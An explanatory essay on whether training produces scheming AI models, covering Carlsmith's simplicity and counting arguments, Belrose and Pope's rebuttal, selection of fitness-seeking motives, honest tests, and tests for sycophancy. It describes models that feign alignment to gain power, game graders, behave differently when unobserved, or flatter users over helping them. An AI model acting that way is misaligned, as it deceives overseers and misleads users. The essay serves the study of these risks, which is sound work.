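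To test the argument from simplicity, researchers could fine-tune copies of a pretrained model to pursue goals of increasing complexity, all built from concepts the model already has, and count the examples each copy needs to learn its goal. If the number hardly rises, the intended goal's disadvantage does not grow with its complexity.

### Carlsmith's doubts about simplicity

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level and trained by ordinary methods. Simplicity contributes little to that estimate. Because pointing to an existing concept seems to take so little, Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

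Carlsmith compares the computation a schemer uses in deciding to play along with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and the decision takes ten of them, the schemer loses 0.1% of its computation. Even if a concept takes a million parameters, which is a generous estimate, the simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network.

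The two percentages can't be compared directly, because nobody knows how much reward a model loses with 0.1% less computation or 0.0001% fewer parameters. The first figure also looks too high for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before answering. Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy, and notes that it might not apply to models with memory or more repeated processing.

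A direct test would be to deliberately build a schemer and compare its reward with an ordinary model's under a strict limit on reasoning. If the schemer earned just as much, the extra reasoning it has to do would offer little protection against scheming.

### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On a strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.

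Carlsmith doubts this version. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence about where Bob eats, because he might prefer Mexican food. Large ratios can also be easy to overcome. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, 100 steps of gradient descent would be enough to cancel the difference if each step halved the options. Carlsmith accepts a vaguer version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out.

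Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and their sums can take 19,999 values. Almost every function that gives the right sum for 992 training pairs gives wrong answers for most others. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect a network trained on those 992 pairs to fail on new ones, but networks do learn to add them. Belrose and Pope conclude that a network isn't more likely to learn a function from a particular class just because that class has more members. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

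In the discussion below the essay, several readers replied that the count should give simple functions more weight, because more parameter settings implement them. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But another reader objected that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the weighting and very little on the number of goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments, which requires that there be no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome, and simplicity bias could be such a reason.

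The test problems in the addition example are of the same kind as the training problems, so they include no conflict examples. The example therefore gives Belrose and Pope good evidence that networks don't learn arbitrary rules, but it doesn't show that a network will choose the intended rule over a simple proxy.

They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. This could be measured, and their view would lose support if ordinary training, not intended to produce a schemer, led to a model that behaved well until it saw a small sign that nobody could correct it. The late o3 checkpoint did change its behaviour sharply when its beliefs about the grader changed, but changing those beliefs took fine-tuning on thousands of documents, which is not a subtle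 cue.

### How selection could shape motives

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses less on scheming and more on how training selects motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motivations would lead a model to act in ways that increase those motivations' influence in deployment. In the simplest version of their analysis, three kinds of model do this as well as possible. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers pursue a later consequence of being selected, such as long-term power. The third kind has a mixture of narrower motivations that together earn full reward.

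All three fit training equally well, so which one training produces depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include simplicity, speed and the effects of pretraining. A schemer may also turn into a reward-seeker. During training it always has reason to seek reward, so the part of the network that handles other situations could deteriorate.

The weak point of this account is that it doesn't specify how much lost reward a favourable prior can make up for. An intended motivation that earns slightly less than the maximum reward could win or lose, and either result would fit the model. To predict which, researchers would have to measure the priors before training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

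Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* shows that "seeks reward" is itself ambiguous. A model could seek the total reward for an episode or the return on its current action, which is

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two are equal at every step, so training can't distinguish them. A model could also seek deployment for its own sake and behave in the same way.

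"Honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated environment, could separate some of these goals. A model that cares only about immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum if it believes the offer. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting could reveal that it doesn't have the intended goal. Refusal is therefore not good evidence of the intended goal, and training a model until it refuses may select for models that want to be deployed.

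In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described misalignment in existing models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. The trend in o3 fits that description. In a small test on Olmo 3, however, more reinforcement learning did not increase grader-following. The same result in most other models would count against the view that such training generally favours fitness-seekers.

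### An assistant that helps and pleases

Suppose a company wants a helpful assistant and trains it on 100,000 conversations in which the most helpful reply is always the one the user likes best. Cotra compares this position to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it. The candidates include Saints, who want to help the child, Sycophants, who want to make the child happy, and Schemers, who want the company. All three types can do well in a trial that the child designs.

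One example of a conflict is a user who hopes to hear praise for a business plan with a serious flaw. The table compares a helper and a pleaser with an assistant that does whatever it expects to earn a high rating.

| Situation | Helper | Pleaser | Rating-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants working code and rates the reply | Working code | Working code | Working code |
| User wants praise for a flawed plan and rates the reply | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan | Praises the plan |
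| The same plan, but an expert rates the reply | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan | Points out the flaw |
| The same plan, and the assistant believes nobody is rating | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan | Unclear |

The first premise is unlikely to hold exactly if the ratings come from users. Suppose helping and pleasing diverge in 1% of the conversations, and the ratings reward pleasing in those 1,000 cases. Training would then favour the pleaser even if helping were just as easy to learn. If experts rated those 1,000 replies instead, the ratings would favour the helper over the pleaser, but they would fit the rating-seeker equally well.

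The assistant could also learn a mixture of the two goals. Suppose it scores a reply as *a* × help + *b* × please, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. If an honest reply rates 1 point higher on help and a flattering one rates 2 points higher on please, the assistant prefers the honest reply, by 3 to 2. If the flattering reply rates 4 points higher on please, the assistant prefers that one, by 4 to 3. This assistant would look like a pure helper in a test with only mild conflicts, so researchers need a series of conflicts in which the honest reply disappoints the user more and more.

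If the tie were exact, we couldn't predict from existing experiments which goal the assistant would learn. Pleasing users may seem more available because they often reveal what they want to hear, whereas helping them can require understanding the problem. But the assistant has learned a lot about good advice from pretraining, and it can be prompted to be helpful. Sycophancy's weakness in the contests between text features doesn't settle the question either, because those contests tested whether a classifier could use sycophancy to sort passages, and none of them set pleasing a user against helping one.

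Changing a model's beliefs could be a better test than the business plan, which a capable assistant might recognise as a test. A member of Højmark's team has said that this method could probably measure sycophancy, although the team has not explored this use. Researchers could choose two styles of answer, such as worked steps and a short summary. One copy of the assistant would read documents reporting that users enjoy worked steps but learn more from summaries, and another copy would read the reverse. The researchers would then compare how often each copy used worked steps, as with the grader gap. A pleaser would use them more often after reading the first set of documents, and a helper after the second.

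A rating-seeker could do either, depending on what it assumes the grader wants. So the researchers would need to run the test twice, once with documents in which the grader rewards what users enjoy and once with documents in which it rewards what users learn from.
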